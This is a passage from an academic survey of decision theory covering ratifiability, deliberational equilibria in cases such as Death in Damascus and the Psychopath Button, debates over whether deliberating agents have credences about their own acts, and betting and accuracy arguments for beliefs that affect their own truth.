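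Skyrms suggests that mixed acts would provide a ratifiable option if they carried no penalty and were uncorrelated with the states. Joyce argues that this isn't enough. If choosing a mixed act gives the person no evidence about the state, its value lies between those of the pure acts, so one of the pure acts is better unless they are all equal. Suppose that when the traveller chooses the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying is then worth 5, going is worth 4 and tossing the coin is worth 4.5. The coin isn't ratifiable, although her prospects are far better with it than with either pure act. It becomes ratifiable only if choosing it makes her credence that Death is in Damascus exactly 0.55.

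The coin may not be available on these terms. Skyrms notes that using it might be expensive, or that the predictor might foresee how it lands. Joyce adds that there could be a penalty for randomising, and that the person could ignore the coin once it had landed. The traveller would have a reason to ignore it if she knew that the probability of Death being in Damascus was slightly above 0.55, because she would then prefer Aleppo even if the coin landed heads.

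### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" (2007) describes a problem in which CDT seems to give a definite but wrong answer. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 0 to him, killing the psychopaths and surviving is worth 10, and pressing it and dying is worth −90. If *p* is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*. Let *p* be 0.9 if he presses and 0.02 if he doesn't. At first he thinks there is a 5% chance that he will press, so *p* is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064. Pressing is then worth 3.6, so CDT favours it given his present credences. But if he presses, *p* is 0.9 and his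 expected value is −80.

Requiring a ratifiable choice rules out pressing. It also rules out leaving the button alone, because if we suppose that Paul leaves it alone, *p* falls to 0.02 and pressing is worth 8. Critics therefore object that the requirement yields no recommendation just where people need advice. Schwarz notes in its defence that every existing decision theory yields none for some problems, for example when an expected utility is undefined. This doesn't help much with Paul's problem, where all the utilities are defined and most people think the answer is obvious.

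One could add a rule for cases where no option is ratifiable. Skyrms suggests that a person who sees she is in such a case may as well maximise U by her current credences and put up with the regret, so Paul would press the button. Egan considered a rule that selects the option with the highest V among the ratifiable options, or among all the options if none is ratifiable. Under this rule Paul doesn't press, since 0 is better than −80. But a causal decision theorist thinks V is irrelevant in Newcomb's problem, so she needs a reason why it should become relevant when no option is ratifiable.

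We can give a better reply using deliberational dynamics. Paul's 5% credence that he will press doesn't take into account that he has now found a reason to press. As he corrects for this, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. He reaches equilibrium when *p* is 0.1 and his credence that he will press is 1/11, or about 9%. In his later discussion of the case, Schwarz again thinks a rational agent should end up undecided, because any inclination towards one option gives Paul more reason to take the other.

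On Joyce's view, however, Paul may rationally press the button once he has reached this equilibrium, because both options are worth 0. Many people will find this as hard to accept as Egan's original result. *Smokers and psychos* gives a reason to accept it by arguing that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. In both, the critic relies on what an act would reveal about something the agent can't change, so it is hard to take both boxes and also dismiss CDT because of the button. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, defends CDT differently, as a theory of rational decisions rather than rational acts. A decision can change a person's beliefs apart from any effect of the act itself, much as in Jeffrey's original distinction.

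What a person holds fixed while she deliberates also affects how far an equilibrium leans towards one option. Joyce shows this with another of Egan's cases, the Murder Lesion. A woman is deciding whether to shoot a king. Shooting is worth 10 to her if she hits him and −10 if she misses, and refraining is worth 0. She will miss only if she has a certain brain lesion. 70% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Her credence that she has it is 0.3 at first, so shooting has an expected value of 4. She reaches equilibrium when that credence is 0.5.

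Her equilibrium credence that she will shoot is 0.6 if she holds fixed what shooting would indicate about the lesion, and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 if she holds fixed how the lesion affects people's choices. Joyce prefers the second method in this case because it treats her choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but he has no principled argument against the first. The first method also gives the traveller's 0.5625, by holding fixed Death's accuracy for each choice.

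### When the only ratifiable option is a poor one

A more serious objection is that ratifiability can favour an option nobody should want. Schwarz gives an example that develops an objection Skyrms raised in 1984. A woman can open a black box, open a white box, or leave both closed and receive one cent. A predictor who is never wrong has already decided what to put in the boxes. If he foresaw that she would open the black box, he put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If he foresaw that she would open the white box, he put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. If he foresaw that she would leave both closed, he put nothing in either.

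Opening either box is self-frustrating, because whichever one she opens, the other has more in it. The only ratifiable option is to leave both closed, because supposing she does that, she gets a cent and would get nothing by opening a box. But if she does open a box, she is certain to get at least a dollar. Anil Gupta gave Egan a similar case, in which cigar smokers and cigarette smokers would each do better to switch to the other product. Only abstaining is ratifiable, although neither kind of smoker would do better to abstain. Egan concluded that no theory based on ratifiability could handle such cases.

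Schwarz replies that the objection leaves out an option. A person who deliberates chooses a state of mind, since she can decide to go to Aleppo and still fail to get there. If states of decision are options, states of indecision should be options too. In the problem with the two boxes, one such state is ratifiable. The woman's credence that she will open the black box is then about one in a thousand, she is otherwise confident of opening the white one, and opening either is worth about $999 to her. This state is better than leaving both boxes closed, whether she values it by her initial credences or on the supposition that she is in it. The reply also answers the silence objection, because the traveller and Paul now each have a ratifiable state of indecision.

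The reply is attractive, but it works only if people can always stay undecided without being worse off for it. Schwarz wonders what to say if someone punishes indecision, or if the agent dislikes leaving things open. One could answer that ideal agents can always stay undecided in this way, but that makes the theory less useful to anyone who isn't ideal.

A case from Spencer and Wells causes trouble even if indecision carries no penalty. A woman can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If he predicted that she would take one box, he put all the money in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. None of the three options is ratifiable. Because the boxes always hold $100 in total, at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more by her own credences, so if she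 follows CDT and her utility is linear in money, she will never prefer the envelope. She ends up undecided between A and B, and if the Frustrater is never wrong, she gets nothing.

Solomon replies in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that risk aversion can account for the appeal of the envelope, but grants that it can't solve all of CDT's problems. Suppose a woman with $50 to her name has logarithmic utility. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $36.60 to her, so she prefers the envelope while she is torn between A and B. But as she becomes confident that she will take the envelope, she also becomes confident that each box contains $50, so the risk disappears and she prefers a box again. If she treats A and B alike, she reaches equilibrium with a credence of about 0.27 that she will take the envelope, compared with zero if her utility were linear.

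## Can a bet measure the probability of something the bettor controls?

Accepting an ordinary bet can also be self-ratifying or self-frustrating. Suppose a bookie offers a woman a bet that costs 50 and pays 100 if she finishes a job by Friday. Both figures are in units of utility, so it doesn't matter how much she values an extra dollar. She believes that organised people are more likely than others both to accept such bets and to finish their jobs, but that holding the bet wouldn't make her work any harder. Accepting is therefore evidence that she will finish, but doesn't affect whether she does. Her credence that she will finish is 0.7 given that she accepts and 0.4 given that she refuses.

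Refusing is worth 0 to her. If we suppose she accepts, the bet is worth 0.7 × 100 − 50 = 20, so accepting is ratifiable. If we suppose she refuses, the bet is worth 0.4 × 100 − 50 = −10, so refusing is ratifiable too. At a price of *x*, these values are 70 − *x* and 40 − *x*, so both options are ratifiable at every price from 40 to 70.

The two chances could also be swapped, perhaps because people who accept such bets are overconfident and take on too much work, while those who refuse are careful and usually finish. The bet is then worth −10 if we suppose she accepts and 20 if we suppose she refuses. At every price between 40 and 70, whichever option she settles on, the other one looks better.

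| Chance of finishing | Bet's value at 50, supposing she accepts | Bet's value at 50, supposing she refuses | Ratifiable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 if she accepts, 0.4 if she refuses (evidence only) | 20 | −10 | Both |
| 0.4 if she accepts, 0.7 if she refuses (evidence only) | −10 | 20 | Neither |
| Accepting raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 | 20 | 20 | Accepting |

In the first two cases she has no unique fair price, although her utility is linear. Let *a* be her credence that she will accept the bet. In the first case, her credence that she will finish is 0.4 + 0.3*a*, so under causal decision theory (CDT) the most she will pay is 40 + 30*a*, which ranges from 40 to 70. In the second case, the most she will pay is 70 − 30*a*. At any price from 40 to 70, deliberation takes her to an equilibrium where she is indifferent between buying and not buying. At 55, for example, she reaches equilibrium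 with credence 0.5 that she will accept. A psychologist therefore couldn't identify a unique fair price by looking for one that leaves her indifferent.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives her a definite highest price, 70 in the first case and 40 in the second, because it always values the bet conditional on her accepting it. But she still has no fair price if selling the bet gives the same evidence as refusing it. In the first case she would buy at up to 70 and sell at 40 or more, so at 55 she would expect to gain 15 from either side of the bet. In the second case she would neither buy nor sell between 40 and 70. Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that measuring credences by fair bets requires assuming that neither kind of gap occurs.

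The third row of the table is a simpler case. If holding the bet would make her work harder and so raise her chance of finishing from 0.4 to 0.7, accepting has an expected gain of 20 whatever she thinks she will do (leaving aside how much she dislikes the extra work). Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay up to 70. That price matches her chance of finishing *if she bets on it*, whereas her credence that she would finish was only 0.4 before the bookie appeared. If she sold the bet instead, she would lose 100 by finishing, so her lowest selling price might be well below 40.

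A person's credence in a proposition can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it, and only the second is relevant to whether she should buy the bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the interference problem in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*.

### Spohn's argument

The woman might be unsure whether she would finish the job even if she tried her hardest. It is harder to see what a bet on the act she is choosing could measure. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that people who are deliberating have no credences, or at least none they can use, about which option they will choose. Levi sums this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

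Rabinowicz separates two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1. On the strong version, she doesn't give them credences at all. If the strong version is true, there are no act credences, and the deliberational equilibria of the last section don't exist.

Spohn's 1977 argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, starts with a choice between two acts, A and B, where A is worth 4 less. A bet on A outweighs this difference if its net gain is more than 4. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the gain is 5, so the agent should take the bet and do A. If it costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, so she should decline it and do B. Yet both bets have a betting quotient of two thirds. She would also accept a bet that costs 95 and pays 100, at a quotient of 0.95, and decline one that costs 1 and pays 4, at a quotient of 0.25.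 Her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the quotient, so no quotient could represent her credence that she will do A.

Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is certain to do A once she has bet on it, but betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it. Suppose A is worth 0 to her and B is worth 4, and she takes the first bet, which costs 10 and pays 15. She ends up with 5 if she then does A, but with −6 if she does B. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that she will do A, betting is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.9, and she would do better to decline and do B for 4. She should accept only if her credence that she would do A is at least 10/11. For a bet that costs 95 and pays 100, the minimum is 95/96, so the price does matter.

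She could avoid these doubts by being certain that she is rational. But if she can also work out which option is rational, she will be certain which one she will choose. That contradicts the weak thesis, which Spohn surely didn't mean to deny.

### A bet that the bettor forgets

Rabinowicz restates Spohn's idea in a form that doesn't need certainty. Suppose the agent thinks it unlikely that she will do A. A bookie then offers her a bet on A with a gain of more than 4. She now thinks it likely that she will accept, and likely that if she accepts she will do A. The offer alone has raised her credence in A. A betting quotient is meant to reflect how she would respond to a bet *if* someone offered it, so it can't measure a credence that the offer changes.

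This argument would also rule out a person's credences about their own future acts. A bet today on whether a man will go running next Sunday gives him a reason to go, so offering him the bet raises his credence that he will. Spohn considered accepting this consequence in 1978 but later allowed credences about future choices, and Levi has always allowed them. Planning would be hard without them, since people often choose a first step because of what they expect to do next.

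To block the unwanted conclusion, Rabinowicz imagines that the man will forget the bet as soon as he accepts it. The bet stays in force, but he is reminded of it only after Sunday. It can't give him a reason to run, so his price for it can reflect his credence that he will run anyway. The bets that measure credence in other things are fictional too. A real bookie's offer to sell a bet on rain might suggest that she knows something about the weather, so we imagine that the offer comes from someone with no inside knowledge.

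If the device works for next Sunday, it might seem to work for the present choice too, and then the argument would prove nothing. Defenders of the strong thesis can reply that a person who decides on the bet and the act at the same moment has no time to forget. Rabinowicz finds this reply convincing, but only against the view that credences are always betting quotients. He concludes that if offering a bet would change a credence, we can't measure the credence that way, but it may still exist.

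He also describes an arrangement that might measure it. The agent agrees to trade a bet on A at a stated price without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. This resembles the procedure in the first section, where a psychologist names the stake only after the man has named his quotient. If her credence in A is *p*, the stake is *S* and the price is *C*, buying is worth *pS* − *C* to her and selling is worth *C* − *pS*. One is the negative of the other, so one of them is below zero unless both are zero. If she judges the arrangement by its worst expected value, she will agree only when *C*/*S* equals *p*. She also gains no motive to do A or avoid it, because she doesn't know which side of the bet she will be on.

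But the arrangement depends on her having no idea at all which side she will get. If she suspects that she will be the buyer, she has a reason to do A. She must also use that cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Rabinowicz notes that under Levi's own rule she would refuse. He doesn't think anyone could use the method in practice. Its purpose is to show that a credence about a present choice can still be connected to some kind of betting.

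### Levi's four options

Levi treats the act and the bet as a single choice. Suppose again that B is worth 4 more than A, and that a bookie offers the agent a bet on B that costs *C* and pays 10. She has four options:

| | Takes the bet on B | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Does B | 4 + 10 − *C* | 4 |
| Does A | −*C* | 0 |

At any price up to 10, doing B and taking the bet is at least as good as every other option. She should therefore be willing to pay up to the full stake, so her betting quotient for B is 1. If betting quotients are credences, she is certain that she will do B.

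Levi combines this with the weak thesis. In his view, if she is certain that she won't do A, A isn't available to her. The same reasoning applies to every inferior option in every choice, so the only options available to a rational person would be the rationally permissible ones. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that people should have such credences about their options while deliberating.

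One way to resist the argument is to deny that being certain what you will choose makes your other options unavailable. Hieronymi argues in a draft, *Prediction and Decision* (2026), that a person can be certain what she will choose and still have to choose it. Suppose a woman trusts a friend who tells her that she will decide to adopt a child. She is now confident that she will, but the decision is complicated and she hasn't made it yet. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, her confidence in her friend grows, and she doesn't have to set it aside in order to decide. Deciding would be pointless if she believed that the outcome didn't depend on her decision. Someone with a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness may believe this about the illness while being quite uncertain whether she will develop it.

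This seems right, and it weakens Levi's conclusion. An agent who knows how she decides could be certain that she will do B and still believe that she would do A if she decided to. Principles of choice could then rule out A even though she is sure that she won't do it.

The other way is to deny that her betting quotient for B is 1. Rabinowicz points out that someone willing to do two things together may not be willing to do either one regardless of the other. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if there is any doubt about whether he will swerve. Similarly, an agent who pays 10 for a bet that pays 10 can't make a profit, and she loses the whole 10 if she fails to do B. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that she won't do B, her expected loss is 0.5.

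In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that this doubt cannot arise. "Take the bet and do B" is one of the bettor's options, so if she chooses it, she will carry it out. To consider the bet separately, she would have to treat whether she does B as outside her control. A betting quotient could then measure her credence that she will do B, regardless of her preference for B over A, but she would no longer be deliberating between A and B.

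Levi also says that critics have taken his argument to prove more than he intended. He doesn't claim that credences about one's own options are incoherent. His conclusion depends on two assumptions: that such credences are also betting quotients, and that principles of choice must sometimes exclude an available option. Someone could drop the first assumption and keep the credences, but he thinks they would then be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

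The two therefore agree that a bet made together with the act doesn't measure a credence that the agent will do it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why using Ramsey's theory, in which a credence is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. If an agent is deciding whether to do A, a side bet on A only adds one fixed reward to doing A and another to not doing it. Her response may show which reward she prefers, but it can't show how likely she thinks she is to do A, because she can make the bet win or lose as she pleases. The remaining dispute is whether she can have a credence that no bet of this kind measures.

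### What depends on act credences

If act credences don't exist, many other credences have to go as well. Suppose the woman with the job says that her credence in finishing is 0.55, but she hasn't decided about the bet. In the first version of the example, this credence equals 0.4 + 0.3*a*, so *a* must be 0.5. If she can't have a credence that she will accept, she can't have one that she will finish either. More generally, for any event E that is more or less likely given A than given not-A,

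P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

By this formula, a person with credences in E and in E given each option also has a credence in A. The strong thesis therefore applies to everything the act causes or is evidence for.

Levi uses this against Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, the woman's credence that the opaque box contains the million depends on her credence that she will take one box. If she has no credence about her choice, she has none about the box either, and Levi concludes that this isn't a proper decision problem. He therefore thinks such cases can't be used to set EDT against CDT. He still values each act by the probabilities of its consequences given the act, which doesn't require a probability for the act itself.

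Rabinowicz agrees that EDT could survive in this form. Its formula requires only P(S | A), which one can treat as basic instead of as a ratio with P(A) in the denominator. Ramsey thought it evidently possible to have a degree of belief in p given q without having a definite degree of belief in q. But we would have to give up the causal calculations for the traveller in Damascus, because they start from her credence that she will stay, and without it she has nothing to adjust as she deliberates.

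### Whether act credences are useful

Spohn also argues, without appealing to bets, that there is no point in assigning a person credences about her own acts, because she chooses the act she likes best however probable it is. Rabinowicz thinks this is a reason to ignore such credences when choosing, but not to get rid of them. A woman who thought yesterday that she would probably take the train today may still remember her evidence when she comes to decide, and starting to deliberate hasn't given her any reason to doubt it. One could say that she keeps the credence but that the part of her mind that makes choices can't use it. But if the credence does no harm, it is unclear why it should have to be kept from that part of her mind.

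Rabinowicz also thinks such credences may help because someone who considers an option both unattractive and improbable can save time by not thinking about it much. Changing credences also explain why the traveller wavers between Damascus and Aleppo. Spohn objects that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, and he thinks decision theory isn't meant to be one. His objection would apply to Skyrms's model of deliberation too, so its force depends on whether one accepts that model as part of decision theory.

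Joyce also defends act credences. He grants that bets can't elicit them in the usual way, but takes this to show only that they are hard to measure. He agrees with Spohn that it is always a mistake to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". In his view, act credences help explain what people do without justifying it. An agent sees an act as under her control if she believes deciding on it would bring it about. Her confidence in each decision rises and falls as she compares her options. Joyce thinks her evidence supports these changes because beliefs about one's own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling.

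According to Liu and Price, Joyce and Levi differ mostly about words. Joyce counts a growing intention to do A as a belief that one will do A, while Ramsey and Levi count it as something other than a belief. Both sides hold that a deliberating agent may set aside any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. This explains much of the dispute, but the traveller's case shows that some of it is substantive. There is a definite credence at which the traveller should stop deliberating if Joyce is right, but not if Levi is.

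Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis outright, considers several possible uses for credences about one's options, and argues that the gaps the thesis leaves would cause trouble for the foundations of Bayesian theory. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, discuss some of his examples. A diner may have credence ½ this afternoon that he will order red wine tonight. On the strong thesis, that credence vanishes when he begins to deliberate and a new one appears once he decides, though Bayesians hold that credences should change only in response to evidence. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may have credences about what the diner will choose while the diner may not, since the diner has evidence about his own inclinations that they lack.

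Liu and Price compare someone who is deliberating to Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She discovered new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. A policeman who reported that she *is* 75% confident would be misleading us. Her old credence is suspended until she finishes, much as an airport arrivals board gives no arrival time while its flaps are turning. The comparison makes gaps in credence seem less strange, but it doesn't show that deliberation has to create them. As Liu and Price admit, one could just as well say that Miss Marple keeps her old credence and marks it as out of date.

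Liu and Price have a stronger reason for thinking that deliberation creates a gap. When someone asks a person whether she believes it is raining, she normally answers by thinking about the weather, not by gathering evidence about her own mind. Similarly, if the owner of a guest house asks her whether she will have toast this morning and whether she expects to, she would normally answer both questions by deciding whether to have it. She could consult a phone that predicts her breakfasts, but the phone isn't responsible for her decision. Liu and Price don't object to counting the phone's prediction as her credence, so their thesis holds only on a particular understanding of "agent" and "credence".

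### Betting against oneself

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek has missed the difficult cases. Ordering wine is easy, but people also have to decide whether to attempt things they often fail at. Following Berislav Marušić, Vavova describes a woman who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a second case, she would certainly keep up the training, but she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which she has a 30% chance of doing.

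A bookie who just wants to predict the results should offer the same odds in both cases. But Vavova thinks the woman makes a mistake if she treats them alike and bets against herself in both. Whether she keeps training is up to her, but she would be treating it like the result of a lottery. She can't ignore her record either, since it is evidence that she may need help to keep going. Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction without eliminating it.

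Vavova suggests two ways the woman's credences should reflect the difference between her record and a lottery. She might be more confident of succeeding than her 30% record suggests, because the record doesn't constrain her as a lottery does. This violates the usual rule that credence should match known chance. Alternatively, she might keep the 30% estimate but treat it as less reliable than the same figure for the lottery. Either might work, but Vavova doesn't develop them far enough to say what bets the woman should make.

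The bookie has a reason to distinguish the two cases once the woman herself can bet. Betting against finishing would give her a motive to give up training, but she cannot affect the draw for places. Even someone with no interest in her freedom should therefore ask for a different price when selling her a bet against her own success.

### Tiny stakes

Small stakes, which made curved utility nearly linear, sometimes also keep a bet from changing what the bettor does. If B is worth 4 more than A, nobody will switch to A to win a bet that pays a hundredth of a unit.

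Suppose an agent doesn't yet know how much better B is than A. She thinks B's advantage is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 9, and she will learn it before she chooses. Without a bet, she will do A only if the advantage is below zero, so her credence in A is 0.1. If she holds a bet that pays *S* on A, she will do A whenever the advantage is less than *S*. The bet is worth *S*/10 + *S*²/20 to her. The second term comes from the cases where the bet leads her to switch to A. The highest quotient she will accept is therefore 0.1 + *S*/20. At a stake of 1, this is 0.15, well above her credence. At a stake of 0.01, it is 0.1005, which is close enough to her credence for most purposes.

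This works because she buys the bet before she knows which act she prefers. It is therefore a bet on a future choice, and Levi allows credences about future choices. Small stakes don't help when she bets at the moment of choice. If we replace the stake of 10 with 0.01 in the table of Levi's four options, she will still pay the full stake for a bet on the act she prefers.

Small stakes also don't help when A and B are equally good, even if she buys the bet in advance. A bet on A of any size makes A the better act. She can win the bet by doing A and gives up nothing by not doing B, so she will pay up to the full stake for it. The same is true of a bet on B. Her betting quotient for each act is therefore 1, however small the stake, even if the probability of each is ½.

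Rabinowicz raises the case of equally good options against Levi. If Levi's method of finding betting quotients is correct, two incompatible acts each have probability 1. Levi replies that no rational person would pay the full stake for both bets, and that only the quotient for "A or B" is fixed at 1. But in Rabinowicz's version the agent can take only one of the bets, and she would pay the full stake for whichever one the bookie offered. Levi's reply shows that she is safe from a Dutch book, because once she holds one bet, a second with the same stake adds nothing to what she can win. It doesn't explain why her price for a single bet should count as her credence when one act is better but not when the two are equally good. The package principle also fails here, even though her utility is linear in money.

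At a deliberational equilibrium, options are tied in this way. The traveller stops deliberating when her credence that she will stay in Damascus is 0.5625 and both cities are worth 4.5 to her. If someone then gives her a bet that pays 0.01 if she stays, staying becomes slightly better, and a bet on going has the same effect for going. She could justify paying almost the full 0.01 for either bet, provided she also did the act that would win it, and neither price would depend on her credence of 0.5625.

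If she takes the bet on staying and keeps deliberating, she grows more confident that she will stay, and also more confident that Death is in Damascus. This makes staying less attractive, and she reaches a new equilibrium where her credence that she will stay is about 0.563. The bet has hardly changed her credence, but the options are now tied again, and another tiny bet would break the tie.

With the benevolent predictor from the last section, a tiny bet can have a large effect. When both boxes are worth the same to the woman, her equilibrium is unstable. If she has a bet that pays 0.01 if she takes B, further deliberation will make her certain that she will take B. She can then expect about 5.4 from the box, whereas she could have expected 9 if she had ended up taking A.

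## Do betting arguments hold for beliefs that affect their own truth?

A belief can affect what happens even if nobody bets on it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of Bob, who is about to try to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of success always equals his credence that he will succeed. If he is 90% confident, for example, he has a 90% chance.

Let *p* be a person's credence in an event, and let f(*p*) be the chance of the event when she has that credence. A credence is self-ratifying, or stable, if f(*p*) = *p*. A stable credence is analogous to a ratifiable act, because the person still has reason to hold it when she supposes that she holds it. For Bob, f(*p*) = *p* for every *p*, so every credence is stable.

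A woman taking a driving test also does better when she is confident, but the effect is weaker. If her credence that she will pass is *p*, her chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The two are equal only when *p* = 0.5, so that is the only stable credence. If she starts out 90% confident, her chance is 0.74. If she lowers her credence to 0.74, her chance drops to about 0.64, and further corrections converge on 0.5.

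For some events no credence is stable. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts another of Greaves's examples, in which Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she cannot pretend. She will get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5, so a credence of 0.3 makes the promotion certain and a credence of 0.5 or more rules it out.

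### What a bookie can win

Suppose that all three people have linear utility, that they will buy or sell a $1 bet on the event at the price that matches their credence, and that trading doesn't change their credence. A bookie who knows f and *p* will buy the bet if f(*p*) is above *p* and sell it if f(*p*) is below *p*. His average profit is |f(*p*) − *p*| per dollar of stake.

| Credence | Profit from the driver | Profit from Bob | Profit from Alice |
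|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 cents on average | 0 on average | 80 cents for certain |
| 0.5 | 0 on average | 0 on average | 50 cents for certain |
| 0.9 | 16 cents on average | 0 on average | 90 cents for certain |

At a credence of 0.9, the driver pays 90 cents for a bet that is worth 74 cents on average. She loses money on average but not for certain, since she wins the bet if she passes. Her credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent, and she need not be irrational. If she doesn't know how her confidence affects her driving, the bookie has better information than she does, as he would if he knew that a coin was biased. But if she knows f and her own credence, she knows that her chance of passing is 0.74 and still has a credence of 0.9. The bets then reveal that she violates the usual rule that credence should match known chance.

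Betting gives Bob no reason to prefer any of his possible credences to the others, and it doesn't show whether he understands his situation. Suppose he wrongly thinks that his chance of getting across is 10% regardless of what he believes. His credence is then 0.1, which makes his chance 0.1. If many people like him jump, about one in ten will succeed, as they expected. The bookie can't profit from them and their experience won't correct them, even though each would have been certain to succeed if he had been certain that he would.

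The bookie wins every time against Alice. If her credence is 0.3, he buys the bet from her for 30 cents, she gets the promotion, and she has to pay him a dollar. If her credence is 0.5, he sells her the bet for 50 cents and she doesn't get the promotion.

### A sure loss without incoherence

By the converse Dutch book theorem, a bettor with coherent credences is safe from a sure loss, that is, a loss whatever happens. Alice has coherent credences of 0.3 that she will get the promotion and 0.7 that she won't, yet she is certain to lose 70 cents. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem also covers the case in which she doesn't get the promotion and keeps the 30 cents. That case can't occur while her credence is 0.3, so her loss is sure only if we count just the cases compatible with her having the credences she has.

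Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, shows that counting only those cases makes it too easy to class people as incoherent. Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but her credence that she has this credence is only 0.8. She therefore considers it fair to charge 80p for a bet that pays £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. If she sells the bet, she is bound to lose 20p, and a bookie who knew only her credences would know this in advance. Mahtani thinks Charlotte may still be coherent, just as a person can be coherent without knowing her blood group or whether she is in love.

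Mahtani proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money however we interpret the claims involved, as long as logical words such as "not" and "all" keep their meanings. Someone who pays 60p for a £1 bet that all whales are mammals, and 50p for a £1 bet that not all whales are mammals, loses 10p whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. Charlotte's bet doesn't show incoherence by this test, because it would make a profit if "credence" meant something else. Alice's loss doesn't either, because it depends on what "promotion" means. The test preserves the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms, but it doesn't settle what Alice should believe.

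Apart from her financial difficulty, she can't be coherent if she knows her boss's rule and is certain what her own credence is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is below 0.5, she can infer that she will get it, so her credence should be 1. If it is 0.5 or more, she can infer that she won't, so her credence should be 0. Either way, her credence isn't what she took it to be. Campbell-Moore finds the same conflict in a sentence that describes its own probability as less than a half. With such a sentence, a bookie doesn't need to know about a boss, because the person's credence determines whether the sentence is true.

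### Caie's case for incoherent credences

In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), Michael Caie argues from cases like this one that incoherent credences can be better than coherent ones. His main argument concerns accuracy, or how close credences are to the truth. A common measure is the Brier penalty, which for a credence *p* is (1 − *p*)² if the proposition is true and *p*² if it is false, summed over all the propositions.

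De Finetti connected this measure to betting. As *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* explains, credences avoid a sure loss exactly when no rival credences have a lower squared-error penalty in every case. Accuracy can therefore support the probability axioms without mentioning bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* considers someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. The aim is to show that some other set of credences would be more accurate however the die landed.

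Suppose that Alice has credence 0.5 that she will get the promotion and credence 1 that she won't. These add up to 1.5. Compare them with the coherent credences 0.25 and 0.75:

| Credences for and against promotion | Penalty if she gets it | Penalty if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The coherent credences have a penalty 0.125 lower in each column. But if Alice had them, she would get the promotion, and her penalty would be 1.125. With the incoherent credences, she doesn't get it, and her penalty is only 0.25. The dominance argument for coherence fails here, like the one against studying for the exam, because her choice affects which column is actual. Her lowest possible penalty with coherent credences is 0.5, when both credences are 0.5.

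According to Campbell-Moore, Caie wants to modify the accuracy and Dutch book arguments in the same way, so that the agent should care about her inaccuracy, or her payoffs, only in the worlds that could be actual if she had the credences she is considering. Alice loses money whatever precise credence she has in her promotion, so the modified Dutch book argument can only compare the sizes of her losses.

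Suppose the bookie can stake up to $1 on each proposition. If her credence is 0.5 that she'll get the promotion and 0.5 that she won't, he sells her a bet on the promotion for 50 cents and buys from her a bet against it for 50 cents. She doesn't get the promotion, so she loses 50 cents on each bet, for a total of $1. No coherent credences would lose her less. If her credences are instead 0.5 and 1, she still loses 50 cents on the first bet but nothing on the second, because it now costs a dollar and pays a dollar.

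Caie seems right that the usual accuracy argument doesn't apply to Alice, because it assumes that her credences don't influence the facts. It is less clear that she should have the incoherent credences, since Ramsey's objection still applies to them. She values a $1 bet on her promotion at 50 cents. She could get the same payoffs by holding a dollar and owing someone a $1 bet against her promotion, but she values that combination at nothing. She also has to remain 50% confident that she will be promoted while being certain that she won't be, because she would be promoted if her credence fell any lower.

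### Buying accuracy with a false belief

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's modifications because they would require much else that seems irrational, such as assigning different credences to logically equivalent sentences. Suppose Alice has one credence in "I will get the promotion" and another in "it is not the case that I will not get the promotion", and her boss responds only to the first credence. She minimises her penalty by assigning 0.5 to the first sentence, which makes both sentences false, and 0 to the second.

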